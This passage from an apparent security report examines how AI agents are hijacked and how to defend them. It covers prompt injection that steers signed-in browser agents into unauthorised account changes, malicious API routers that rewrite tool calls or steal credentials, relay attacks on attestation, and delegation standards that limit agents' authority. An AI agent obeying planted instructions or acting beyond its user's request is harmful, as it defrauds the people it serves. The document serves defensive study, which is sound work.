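OpenAI's Codex also carried out 40 of the 44 attacks. xAI's Grok Build carried out 38 and failed at two others because it made faulty calls or gave up. It completed the fewest legitimate tasks.

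The design of the interface made much more difference. With an interface that exposed the service's original functions, 42 attacks worked, compared with 17 for one that accepted only questions in ordinary language and translated them into fixed fields. But the second interface supported only 23 of 50 ordinary tasks, while the first supported 46.

Yang and colleagues built the interfaces and chose the flaws, so they don't present the 91% success rate as an estimate for real services. They also gave the agents no extra security instructions and approved every action automatically, because in this scenario the person giving approval is the attacker. The agents called functions directly, without using a browser. The results therefore don't measure how easily a stranger can mislead an agent in a signed-in session, but they suggest that the electricity company shouldn't count on a customer's agent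 to filter out harmful requests.

### Relay or confused deputy?

A hijacked session is arguably a relay attack. In the restaurant fraud, the diner's card sends a genuine answer to the jeweller's terminal, but the payment benefits someone else and the diner doesn't know about it. When a stranger misleads the agent, the electricity company receives a genuine cookie with a request that benefits someone else, while the customer is in the kitchen. In both frauds, a check passes even though the person it was meant to verify isn't taking part.

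Unlike in a relay attack, nobody in a hijacked session passes messages between the company and the attacker. The attacker can write an instruction, perhaps in a calendar invitation, and leave it to take effect weeks later. The agent also already has the customer's authority, whereas a relay needs none of its own.

A perfect test of distance and timing would stop the restaurant fraud but not the hijacked session, because the customer's phone, the laptop and the agent's browser are all in the same house. This difference supports reading the agent as a confused deputy.

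Trail of Bits, a security company, reports its own tests of agentic browsers in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* and compares the problem in these browsers to cross-site request forgery. In that older attack, a malicious page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in, and the browser automatically attaches the user's login cookie. The web industry spent years building defences against it.

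Agents may be harder to repair. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He explains that developers stopped SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, because database software can keep instructions and data strictly apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no such separation, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

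In the cases that Yang and colleagues tested, the agents passed on most attacks unchanged, much as a relay would, but the attacker was the customer and gave the orders openly. Neither "relay" nor "man-in-the-middle" fits these cases, because the fault lay in the service, which let the customer do something it should have refused.

The comparison to a relay attack does point to a real problem, because the company may be relying on hours-old evidence that its customer is present. The comparison is closer when the person signs in through a remote browser, because the login itself then passes through a distant machine.

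### Defences that follow from each reading

A company that saw these attacks as relays would add checks of nearness and freshness. Checking nearness wouldn't help here, because everything is already near, but checking freshness could. If the company asked for the passkey again before any change to the refund account, the 9:06 request would trigger an unexpected prompt, which the customer might refuse. This would help less if the agent filled in the wrong payee at 9:04, when the customer expects to approve a payment. Unless the prompt shows the payee and the customer reads it, the customer would approve the payment by fingerprint without knowing who it was going to, just as the diner entered a PIN without knowing what it authorised.

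Seeing the agent as a confused deputy leads to limits on what it may do and on how text from strangers can influence it. David C recommends restricting the agent's actions with fixed rules enforced outside the model. He also cites the principle that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Under that principle, an agent reading a stranger's message could not act on the customer's electricity account.

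Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, and asking the user to log in there when a task requires it. This removes the inherited session but also much of the convenience. As a longer-term solution, it proposes a version of the same-origin policy for agents. An agent could send requests only to the site whose material is in the conversation, and could send none if the conversation contains material from several sites, because nobody can tell which one influenced it. Under this rule, an agent could read an electricity bill that arrived by email but not pay it on the company's website.

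Wang and colleagues built a more permissive version called SOPGuard. It labels each piece of data with the site it came from and keeps the label when the agent rewrites the data. SOPGuard asks the user for approval before the agent enters data from one site into another. In their tests, this reduced leaks to zero and made the browser 2% to 6% slower. The customer with the emailed bill would have to approve copying the invoice number into the company's payment page, and the protection would depend on how carefully the customer answered such requests.

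Labels of this kind don't help if the stranger's instruction is on the same site as the account. Trail of Bits demonstrated this on Instagram, where a direct message caused the agent to leak the user's contacts or parts of other messages. If the electricity company's site displayed messages from other customers, an instruction in one of them could cause the agent to change the refund account without any data crossing between sites. A credential that only let the agent pay the bill would prevent that change.

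## Measurements of services between an agent and its model

In the browser tests, an attacker had to write something that the agent would read and the model would follow. An attacker between the agent and its model can change the model's answer before it reaches the agent, without having to influence the model.

Most agents are ordinary programs that call a language model over the internet. The agent sends the model the user's request and whatever it has read so far. The model's answer may include a tool call, which is an instruction in a fixed format to, for example, submit a form or run a command. Many agents send this traffic through a router, a service that receives requests at one address and forwards them to one of several model providers. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use routers so that they need fewer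 access keys, pay less, and can switch models if one fails.

### How the router gets its position

Suppose the customer asks an agent to pay the 120-euro electricity bill, and the agent reaches its model through a router. The agent sends the request and the bill to the router, which forwards them to the model. The model returns a tool call to pay the electricity company 120 euros, and the router passes it back to the agent, which makes the payment on the company's website. If the router changed the account number in the tool call, the agent would pay somebody else.

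An outsider would have to break the encryption, forge a certificate or divert the traffic to make that change. The router doesn't have to do any of this, as Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rewriting the Response Path*. The agent has one encrypted connection to the router, and the router has another to the provider. The router decrypts every message it passes between them, and the user agreed to that by entering the router's address in the agent's settings. The user meant to let the router read and forward messages, but nothing technical stops it from changing them.

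Luo and colleagues examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial router. Of the 25 for which a custom address made sense, 23 let users enter one or supply their own access key. Users may not know how many routers are involved, because a reseller can buy access from another reseller that uses a third service, and each of them can read all the traffic.

Some of these papers call the services "relays". A router that only forwards messages works like a relay, but the attacks described here alter or copy messages, so they are man-in-the-middle attacks.

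### What researchers found in routers on sale

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine routers, one of them paid, inserted malicious code into tool calls. With 17 routers, someone used the Amazon cloud access keys that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one router emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

In the study described in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), researchers opened an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, and carried out every tool call that came back. Two of the nine malicious routers hid their attacks. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only certain sessions in which the agent could act without asking permission. A short test would have missed both, so the true number of malicious routers may be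 higher.

In a separate experiment, the researchers set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other services began sending their customers' traffic through them. Those customers had probably never heard of the routers that could read their work. The decoys received 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, containing 99 different credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval.

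The nine routers were about 2% of the 428 in the study, but most of the 428 came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study did not cover routers that companies run for their own staff. People who run their own router avoid an unknown operator but still face other risks. In August 2026 the developers of LiteLLM, a popular program for running a router, disclosed a flaw for which they had already released a fix. The flaw let any logged-in user make the program send its provider keys to an address the user chose.

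In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses to harmless requests about code and software installation (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). This doesn't contradict the earlier study. Anybody could sign up for these routers in English and pay by card or PayPal. The requests contained no credentials, and the researchers did not execute the tool calls. The sample was also small. If 2% of such routers were malicious, a random sample of 20 would contain none about two times in three.

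Wu and colleagues did find other faults. Four routers returned tool calls for requests that had tools switched off, 30 times in the first round of tests (24 of them at one router) and never in the second. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) than the provider did for the same request. The routers may have added hidden instructions or counted differently, and a customer can't tell which. The researchers advise developers to have the agent's software reject any tool call that the user hasn't permitted.

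### Changing one part of the answer

Liu and colleagues measured what routers on the market do. Luo and colleagues ran a popular open-source router themselves to measure how much damage a router could do. They altered the answers it sent to their own agents, changing only the part that the agent executes.

In the first experiment, agents using five models fixed real bugs in Django, a widely used web framework, while the router tried to add a security weakness to each fix. In 60 attempts, the finished code failed a hidden security check 69% of the time, compared with 10.5% without tampering. It passed the ordinary tests 52% of the time, compared with 58% without it, so a developer relying on those tests would have had little reason to suspect anything.

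The method also worked on agents that don't write code. In one set of simulated tasks, altered tool calls redirected the agent 89% of the time, while direct prompt injection succeeded 43% of the time. Luo and colleagues caution that the two rates aren't directly comparable, because only prompt injection has to get past the model's training. A router changes the model's answer afterwards, so it can succeed even if the model refuses every malicious request.

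Checks on the agent's side don't reliably catch altered tool calls, because the agent never sees the model's original answer and the altered call is valid and plausible. The best detector that Luo and colleagues tried on coding tasks caught 30% of the changes. Liu and colleagues blocked every altered command in their main test with a strict list of permitted websites and software packages, but an attacker who knew about the list got past it every time.

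### A signature from the model's provider

Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign the part of the answer that the agent will execute. For each answer, a program on the provider's side signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s identifies the session, t is the turn in the conversation, q is the agent's request, and c contains the tool calls and the model's reason for stopping. The function κ puts q and c into a standard form, and H reduces each to a short digest. A small program next to the agent calculates b again from the messages it sent and received, and passes the tool call on only if the signature matches. If the router changes the payee, c changes and the check fails. An old answer fails too, because it belongs to a different turn and request.

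The standard form is necessary because honest routers often reorder fields or change the spacing, which would invalidate a signature over the raw message. A dishonest router could remove the signature, so the program has to know in advance which providers sign their answers, and it has to reject any unsigned answer from them. The user must get the list of those providers from a source the router doesn't control.

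A signature could not stop the relay at the office door, but it helps here because the router is supposed to forward everything unchanged. The signature doesn't stop the router from copying a password it forwards, so Luo and colleagues add optional encryption that leaves only routing information, such as the model's name, readable. Without the encryption, the router could also alter the text the agent shows the user, such as its summary of a bill, because the signature doesn't cover ordinary prose.

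In tests, the program rejected every altered tool call and none of the 694 genuine answers. The researchers tested only simple reformatting by one router program, so other honest routers might still cause false alarms. The main obstacle is that providers have to sign their tool calls, and Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that did.

### A router that its operator can't read

In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose AEGIS, a router that works without the provider's help. It handles messages only inside an enclave, an isolated part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The operator still manages accounts and billing from outside the enclave.

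The user needs evidence that the enclave is real, which remote attestation supplies. The hardware calculates a digest of the software it has loaded and signs it, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Before the user's computer sends anything confidential, it checks that:

1. the signature is genuine and the enclave is not in a debugging mode that would expose its contents;
2. the digest matches the published source code, which the user (or the user's coding agent) has reviewed and compiled;
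3. the evidence contains the random number that the user's computer has just sent;
4. the evidence names the certificate of the connection now in use.

The code that handles messages is 851 lines long, which is short enough to review. When Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in a small test version, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. The signed software includes the list of providers the enclave may send messages to, so the operator can't divert messages elsewhere.

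| | Signed answers | Attested router |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to cooperate | The model's provider | The router's operator |
| If the operator tries to change a tool call | The agent's side rejects it | The operator can't reach it |
| What the operator can read | Everything, unless the optional encryption is on | The customer's router key, the provider and account used, token counts, and the size and timing of messages |
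| Median added time | 3 milliseconds per answer | 5.7 milliseconds for a small request, 183 for one of 4 megabytes |

The enclave accounts for 2.0 of the 5.7 milliseconds, and an ordinary router running the same code would add the rest. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds. Earlier research reconstructed text from the size and timing of messages, and Xie and colleagues leave a defence against this to future work. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

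Some routers need to do more than forward messages. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attested router that can switch between approved providers and gives the customer a signed record of what it did. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records that let trusted intermediaries change an answer, as long as the customer can trace each change.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

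Remote attestation is a challenge and response, so it is open to relay attacks. The verifier sends a random number to a machine that is supposed to run approved software. A machine that doesn't run that software can forward the number to one that does, and return the other machine's signed evidence as its own. The signature is genuine, the number is new and the software is approved, but the verifier is connected to a different computer from the one that produced the evidence.

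*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a relay attack in which the attacker's machine reads the customer's messages and forwards them to the real service, so the customer gets correct answers and notices nothing. The proposed solution is to make the evidence cover the key that protects the current connection, which AEGIS does with the connection's certificate. Relayed evidence would name the honest machine's certificate, which the attacker can't use without the matching private key. A passkey defeats a look-alike website in a similar way.

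Protecting the connection isn't enough when the evidence comes from several parts of one computer. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for ordinary applications that use an enclave. The enclave can prove what it is running, but a tampered application might feed it false data. A trusted background program therefore measures the application, and a TPM, the kind of security chip that PayBCR uses for timing, signs evidence about the rest of the system. A tampered application could forward the request for evidence to another, clean computer.

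To prevent this, the background program has its own enclave. Both enclaves get a secret key from the processor. The key depends on the machine and on who signed the enclave's code, so the two keys match only if the enclaves are on the same machine. The background program's enclave encrypts the verifier's random number with its key. The application's enclave encrypts the same number with its own key and compares the results. If the evidence came from another computer, the results differ and the application's enclave does not pass the evidence on.

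Sasaki and colleagues modelled the protocol in the checking program Tamarin, which confirmed that a relay could not succeed in the model. They assume that nobody has tampered with the operating system's core or the background program, or moved the TPM to another computer. Setting up a connection took 1.3 seconds, compared with less than 3 milliseconds for an ordinary encrypted one. That delay would be tolerable once per session but not for every message.

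### A machine instead of a place

Distance bounding shows that a device holding the right key is nearby, while PRA-TLS shows that the evidence comes from the same machine as the enclave, wherever that machine is. For a router, the PRA-TLS guarantee is the useful one, since customers rarely care whether the router is 10 or 1,000 km away.

Distance bounding would be a poor substitute. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) points out that several devices may be within range, so being in range doesn't show that a device is the right one. The time needed to produce an attestation signature also varies far too much for a method that tolerates errors of only a few nanoseconds.

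Location still matters because someone with physical access to a machine may be able to attack its enclave, and then even correctly bound evidence is of little use. *TEE Anchor* (2026) therefore proposes evidence that the machine belongs to a particular organisation that customers trust to keep attackers away from its hardware.

### When every check passes

Suppose the electricity customer's agent uses an attested router and a provider that signs its answers, and the model again follows the planted instruction to change the refund account. The provider signs the tool call because its model produced it. The router delivers the call unaltered, the program next to the agent accepts the signature, and the agent changes the account.

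Xie and colleagues explicitly leave this case out of scope, along with dishonest providers. Their design and the signature both protect the message between the model and the agent, but neither records what the customer asked for, so they can't detect that the customer wanted only to pay a bill.

Neither check directly helps the electricity company, because both end at the agent. The company receives the same request from the customer's logged-in browser whether the tool call came from the model, a dishonest router or a planted instruction. To tell whether a change was authorised, it would need a statement of what the customer had allowed the agent to do.

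## Standards documents: giving an agent its own limited authority

When an agent works in the customer's logged-in browser, the electricity company's records show only the customer. South calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent presents a credential that names both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it. The company can then record which of them acted, refuse whatever the customer didn't allow, and block the agent without blocking the customer.

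Most of the proposals build on OAuth, the standard that lets a calendar app, for example, read a traveller's airline bookings. The traveller logs in and agrees on the airline's own page, and the airline gives the app an access token, so the app never learns the password. By default this is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. Ganesan (2026) argues in *Agent Authenticator* that bearer secrets are riskier with agents than with people, because agents are open to prompt injection, start other programs that their own safeguards don't monitor, and act without a person checking each step.

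### One request for one bill

Suppose the customer wants the agent to read the electricity bill and do nothing else. A careful version of the process, assembled from several of the documents discussed below, could run like this:

1. The agent asks the company's server for the bill without a token. The server refuses, and its reply gives the permission needed ("read bills") and points to the authorisation server, which issues tokens for the company.
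2. The agent sends the customer to the authorisation server's page in the customer's own browser. The customer logs in there with a passkey, and the agent takes no part in the login.
3. The page shows which agent is asking, what it wants to do and for how long. The customer agrees.
4. The browser takes a one-time code back to the agent, which swaps it for a token that stands for the customer. To do this, the agent must reveal a secret whose digest it sent in step 2, so somebody who intercepts the code can't use it.
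5. The agent sends the authorisation server this token and another that identifies the agent. The server returns a new token that names both. This step is the token exchange.
6. During the exchange, the agent proves that it holds a private key, and the authorisation server writes a digest of the matching public key into the new token.
7. The agent sends the company the new token, together with a proof that it has just signed with the private key.

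The new token has the form

token = Sign(authorisation server's key, ⟨person, agent, service, actions, expiry, H(K)⟩)

where K is the agent's public key and H reduces it to a short digest. The proof in step 7 is

proof = Sign(agent's private key, ⟨method, address, time, number⟩)

where the method is the type of web request, the address is where the agent is sending it, and the number is one that the agent uses only once.

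The company checks both signatures and that the proof's key matches H(K). It also checks that the token is for this company, is still valid and allows reading bills, and that the proof is recent and fits this request. If a planted instruction then leads the agent to ask for a new refund account, the company refuses because the token only allows reading bills, whereas it accepted the same request in the signed-in session at 9:06.

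The passkey also goes back to its ordinary role of showing that the customer was at the browser, on the real site, when the agent received its permission. The company doesn't have to assume that the customer is still there when the agent returns for next month's bill.

### What each document ties down

A credential that gives an agent its own limited authority is tied to a person, an agent, a service, an action, a period of time and a key. The existing standards documents each provide some of those ties.

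OAuth Token Exchange, published in 2020, covers step 5. A request carries a subject (the person) and can also carry an actor (the agent), which the new token records in a field called "act". A program that leaves out the actor can get a token naming only the person, so the standard allows impersonation as well as delegation.

DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", dates from 2023 and covers steps 6 and 7. It turns a bearer token into a sender-constrained one. A thief who copies the token can't sign new proofs, and an old proof works for only one address and only for a short time. DPoP adds no information about who granted the authority or what it covers.

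*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how a company can apply its policy when an employee connects one application to another. Employees often reach many applications through one login, which an identity provider runs. If an employee connects two of these applications through ordinary OAuth, the identity provider has no record of the connection. Under the scheme, the first application sends evidence of the employee's login to the identity provider, which checks company policy and returns a signed grant. The first application then exchanges the grant for an access token at the second, which can still refuse the grant.

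The identity provider's policy replaces the consent page, so the employee isn't asked to approve the connection at the second application. This suits an employer with hundreds of staff and dozens of tools. It would work for the electricity customer only if the agent's application and the supplier trusted the same identity provider.

The grant must identify the employee, the application, the receiving service and an expiry time. Permitted actions and a key are optional. If the grant contains a key, the service must reject the grant unless it comes with a matching proof. An identity provider could silently ignore the application's key, so Parecki and colleagues advise the application to check that the grant contains it. In their examples, the grant lasts 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, but the access token that follows lasts a day. Without a key, a thief could use a stolen copy of that token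 for the whole day.

The scheme identifies the application, but that doesn't always identify the agent, since one application may run many agents. Parecki told the Internet Engineering Task Force working group that revision 03 had dropped its advice against sending a separate token for the actor (IETF, 2026). Revision 04 still doesn't define how an identity provider should check such a token. Parecki and colleagues warn that a program might pair a valid login with an unrelated agent's token and obtain a grant that overstates that agent's authority.

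Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For example, a company might run an MCP server with a tool that fetches a customer's latest bill. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in its 28 July revision, makes authorisation optional. Where developers include it, the agent's software must state which server a token is for, and the server must reject tokens meant for anyone else. The server also must not pass the tokens it receives to other services. Otherwise it could become a confused deputy, and a second service could act on authority that the customer gave only to the first.

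The first of these rules has a gap that MCP server developers can't close. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) security considerations, a token can be tied to one server only if the authorisation server supports it. The tokens are also bearer tokens unless an extension adds DPoP.

An agent that uses many tools also deals with many authorisation servers, and a dishonest one could try to obtain a code that an honest one issued. The July revision therefore requires the agent's software to record which authorisation server it expects a response from. If the response names a different server, the software must not send the code. This resembles how a passkey login exposes a look-alike site, except that the authorisation server doesn't yet have to include its name in the response. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that the credentials an application gets from one authorisation server stay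 tied to that server.

The IETF also has drafts specifically about agents. AIMS combines OAuth with workload identity, which gives each running program a short-lived certificate, and with alerts sent to services when somebody loses access. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a standards review published in April, described AIMS as an individual submission with unfinished security sections. By November, Ganesan was citing it as a working-group document. AAuth, an individual draft by Hardt that has reached revision 11, gives each agent a key with which it signs every request.

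| Document | Person | Agent | Service | Action | Time | Key | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange | Yes | Optional | Optional | Optional | Recommended | No | Published 2020 |
| DPoP | No | No | Proof fits one address | Proof fits one request method | Proof must be recent | Yes | Published 2023 |
| Identity-assertion grant | Yes | Application only | Yes | Optional | Yes | Optional | Working-group draft; revision 04 of May 2026 ran until 22 November |
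| MCP authorisation | Usually, through a login | Application only | Yes, if the authorisation server supports it | Recommended | Server rejects expired tokens | Only with an extension | Revision of July 2026; optional for developers |
| AIMS | Through OAuth | Yes, as a running program | Through OAuth | Through OAuth | Through OAuth | Yes, but not to a device | Working-group draft |

A service that needs all six ties has to combine documents. Where the table says "optional", a developer can often make the weaker choice and still conform to the standard, so a customer can't tell from the standard's name which choice the developer made.

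### Most tool servers still use keys that don't expire

Ganesan cites Astrix Security's 2025 analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% needed a credential, 53% relied on static keys (long-lived secrets copied into a settings file), and only 8.5% used OAuth. A static key is a bearer credential that typically doesn't identify the agent using it or the task.

The analysis counts a popular server the same as one that nobody runs, and it predates the July 2026 revision, so the share of agents' traffic that depends on static keys today could be quite different. The rules also leave room for static keys, because an MCP server that runs on the user's own computer should take its credentials from the computer's environment instead of following the OAuth procedure.

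Those credentials leak. Ganesan also cites a 2026 survey by GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed secrets, which found 24,008 secrets in public MCP settings files on the code-hosting site GitHub, 2,117 of them valid. Another survey, cited by Otsuka and colleagues, found that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own.

### The FIDO Alliance's working group

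The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced an Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group on 28 April. The group is meant to work out how people can hand tasks to agents without handing over their credentials, and how a service can verify that an agent acts for a particular person within set limits. It also has to clearly distinguish actions that a person starts from those that an agent starts. Passkeys can't currently make this distinction, because the presence flag records a gesture and has no value for "an agent did this with permission".

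Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired the group at its launch, with vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. A separate group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, handles payments. Several of these companies sell agents or the login systems agents would use, so they could put a standard into their products, but they also have an interest in which design is adopted.

FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists technical extensions, profiles, frameworks and best practices as planned outputs, but no published drafts. The alliance's chief executive still called the problem unresolved in the World Economic Forum article of 18 September, nearly five months after the launch.

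### Inside one company and on the open web

South concludes in the OpenID paper that existing standards work well for one common case, in which an agent uses several tools inside a single organisation while the user is present. The organisation has one identity provider, one set of policies, and administrators who can withdraw access. The electricity customer doesn't have these advantages, because the agent's maker and the supplier may have no relationship.

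Without such a relationship, the consent page may not reliably identify the agent. Earlier MCP practice let any program register itself with an authorisation server and receive an identifier. South calls this a critical flaw because nobody can trace such a program to an accountable party. The July 2026 revision keeps this method only for older systems and makes the preferred identifier a web address where the developer publishes details of the application. The authorisation server can then establish who controls the address, but not whether that party is honest, since a criminal can also publish a plausible page.

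Agents also face decisions that the original permission didn't cover, perhaps hours after the person has left. South recommends CIBA, in which a service contacts a phone the customer registered earlier. The agent can do other work while it waits, and the request can include a description of the action. Otsuka and colleagues object that a method that waits for a person can't keep up with fast, autonomous agents. Both points are fair, since the electricity customer could easily approve one unusual payment a month, but a company's agent might raise hundreds of questions a day.

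### A permission that the person signs

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier proposal with the same lead author as the OpenID paper, uses three tokens. The login provider issues one that identifies the person, and another describes the agent. The person signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two (by a digest, for example) and sets an expiry time or gives an address where a service can check whether the person has withdrawn permission. The delegation token lets a company check the customer's own signature, whereas in the OAuth process above it relies on the authorisation server to confirm that the customer agreed.

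Describing an agent's abilities to a service is useful for more than security. In one example, a doctor's agent that can process only text logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary login. The portal shares a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process, so the doctor receives a recommendation based on only part of the record. If the login had included the agent's limits, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

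South and colleagues separate limits on tasks, such as "sort out my electricity", from limits on resources, such as "read the bills and nothing else". Task limits are closer to what people want, but ordinary software can't enforce such an open-ended phrase, and a model might misinterpret it or follow somebody else's instruction. Resource limits hold even if an attacker has misled the model. South and colleagues therefore suggest that the person write the limits in plain language, that a model translate them into formal rules, and that the person check the rules before ordinary software enforces them. If the rules are too generous and the person misses the mistake, the agent gets the extra permission. South and colleagues leave tests of the translation step to future work.

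### Passkeys for agents

An agent can't use a passkey on its own because each use requires a human gesture. In November 2026, Ganesan published a design meant to give agents the same protection without the gesture.

The agent's keys stay in secure hardware under the control of a separate program, the Agent Authenticator. The model can request an action but can't sign anything. The software that launched the agent reads the service's address from the live connection and supplies it for the signature, much as a browser does when a person logs in. An agent that follows a link to a look-alike site has no key for that address, even if the model treats the site as genuine.

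The person sets the limits in a mandate, which lists the services and actions allowed, the actions that need fresh approval, the expiry date and the minimum level of hardware protection. The person signs it with an ordinary passkey. The challenge is H(mandate) instead of a random number, so the signature covers the whole mandate and existing devices need no changes.

For every request, the Agent Authenticator signs the address, the service's challenge, the digest of the mandate, the action and a counter that must always rise. Two flags replace user presence and user verification. One shows that the action is within the mandate, and the other shows that a person approved this specific action. For an action on the approval list, the person's phone receives a summary and the passkey signs a digest of the exact request, so nobody can use the approval for anything else. The service checks all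 of this before it issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

The phone doesn't need to be near the agent in this design because, unlike in a cross-device login, the signed request identifies the agent's credential and the action. A phone can approve a request from a data centre 1,000 km away, and no other machine can use the approval.

The passkey signs a digest, which nobody can read, so the person still has to trust the software that summarizes the request. A compromised program could display one thing and submit another, as the doctored terminal did in the restaurant. Ganesan assumes that attackers don't have administrator rights on the agent's machine, and notes that people may approve too many prompts without reading them.

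Ganesan hasn't built a full version, so there are no measurements of speed, usability or resistance to attack, and the security analysis is an informal argument. Ganesan considers five real incidents and concludes that the design would have blocked three and limited two. In one of the three, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. That verdict follows fairly directly from the design, since keeping the keys in hardware would have left no credentials on disk to collect. Other verdicts depend on people writing narrow mandates and refusing bad requests, and only a test with users could establish whether they would.

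### When one agent passes work to another

The customer's agent might ask a second agent to find a cheaper tariff. The second agent needs the customer's annual consumption, but not the payment history. Each transfer should pass on the same permissions or a subset of them, so that Sₙ₊₁ ⊆ Sₙ, where Sₙ is the set of permissions after step n.

With Token Exchange, the first agent asks an authorisation server for a narrower token to give to the second. The token's "act" field can nest the record of each earlier agent inside that of the next. Every transfer requires contacting the server, which is slower but makes it simpler to withdraw permission. Macaroons and Biscuits are tokens that let the holder make a narrower copy without contacting anyone. South points out that if the customer then withdraws the first agent's permission, services are not immediately told to reject the copies further down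 the chain. Short expiry times limit the damage, and security alerts between services could speed up withdrawal where both ends support them.

Two proposals try to make the whole chain of delegation visible. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) puts a list of transfers of authority in the agent's identity token. The service must confirm that whoever receives authority at each step is the one who passes it on at the next, that permissions never grow, and that it trusts whoever vouched for each step. Separate signatures on the steps are optional, and without them the service must trust the server that issued the token to have recorded the chain accurately.

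Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, signs each step together with everything before it:

σₙ = Sign(key, ⟨σ₀, step 1, …, step n⟩)

where σ₀ is the signature on the original human authorisation and each earlier step includes its own signature. Changing or removing an earlier step invalidates every signature from that point on. Anybody with the public key and the current session's identifier can check the chain offline. In the current version, however, all signatures use the issuer's key, so they can't show which agent made a particular entry. Dalugoda also stresses that the chain is a record and doesn't enforce anything. A misled agent can add a genuine entry that misdescribes what it is doing.

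Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several transfers of authority, and Ganesan's design, which requires a narrower mandate at each step, is untested. For now, an electricity company that receives a request from an agent acting for a customer's agent has little to check beyond the last token.

### Theft, forwarding and misuse

The table matches the main dangers with the tie that addresses each one, provided that the service performs the check.

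| What happens | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Somebody copies the token and uses it from another machine | The tie to a key |
| Somebody records a request and sends it again | A recent time and a number that works only once |
| A dishonest service tries the token at a different service | The tie to a service |
| A look-alike site forwards the agent's request to the real site | The address in the signed proof |
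| The agent asks for something outside the permission | The tie to an action |
| Malware on the same machine asks the key to sign | None of the six ties; a check on which program is asking may help |
| The customer approves a stranger's agent | None of the six ties; a reliable name on the consent page may help |
| The agent misuses a permission it really has | Nothing in the credential |

The first five rows cover a lot of real fraud, including relay through a look-alike site, where the credential protects an agent roughly as a passkey protects a person. But the address in the proof has to come from the connection itself. If the model could set the address, a planted instruction could make it supply the real site's address while the agent was connected to the fake one.

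Malware on the agent's own machine is closer to the original relay attack. Hardware can prevent anyone from copying the key, but the attacker needs only a signature, just as the waiter's accomplice needed only the card's answer. Ganesan's program signs only for processes it launched. But most desktop operating systems can't prove which process made a request, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. The service would then receive a valid signature made with the agent's key on the agent's machine.

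A customer who approves a stranger's agent is in the same position as the viewer who scanned the "loyalty reward" code. The credential correctly records that the agent acts for the customer. Delegation does help afterwards, because the company's records identify the agent and the customer can cancel just that agent's access.

Misuse that stays within an agent's permissions is the hardest to prevent. One of the five incidents Ganesan describes began with a malicious report posted in a public software project. An agent read the report, followed its instructions, opened the user's private projects and published their contents. A single token covered every project the user could reach, so a narrower one would have limited the damage.

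Narrow tokens don't always help, because an agent can combine them. Suppose the electricity customer gives the agent one token limited to reading bills and another limited to sending email. A planted instruction could lead the agent to read a bill and email the account number to a stranger. The electricity company and the email provider would each see only a permitted request, so detecting the combination would require a control on the agent's side, such as the labels in SOPGuard that track where data came from.

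Payments pose the same problem with more at stake. An agent with permission to "make payments" can pay the wrong person without exceeding that permission. To prevent this, the permission has to specify the payee and the amount, and the payment system has to check both.

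## Payment mandates: what they sign and what security reviews found

When someone pays a 120-euro electricity bill online, their bank usually asks them to confirm the payment on their phone. EU law has required this confirmation, called strong customer authentication, since 2019. The bank must check at least two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

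Online payments also require what specialists call dynamic linking. The bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the approval code works only for that amount and payee. If a criminal changes 120 euros to 1,200 or substitutes another payee, the code becomes invalid. A passkey login isn't tied to a particular payment. Dynamic linking would have helped the diner in the restaurant fraud, since her bank would have shown her the jeweller's name and the price of the ring.

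### Payments when nobody is there

Dynamic linking requires that the customer can see the amount before the payment goes through. European rules also allow payments while the customer is away, but only under narrow conditions. A customer who sets up a subscription approves it at the start, and the bank may let later payments through without a new approval if the payee and the amount stay the same.

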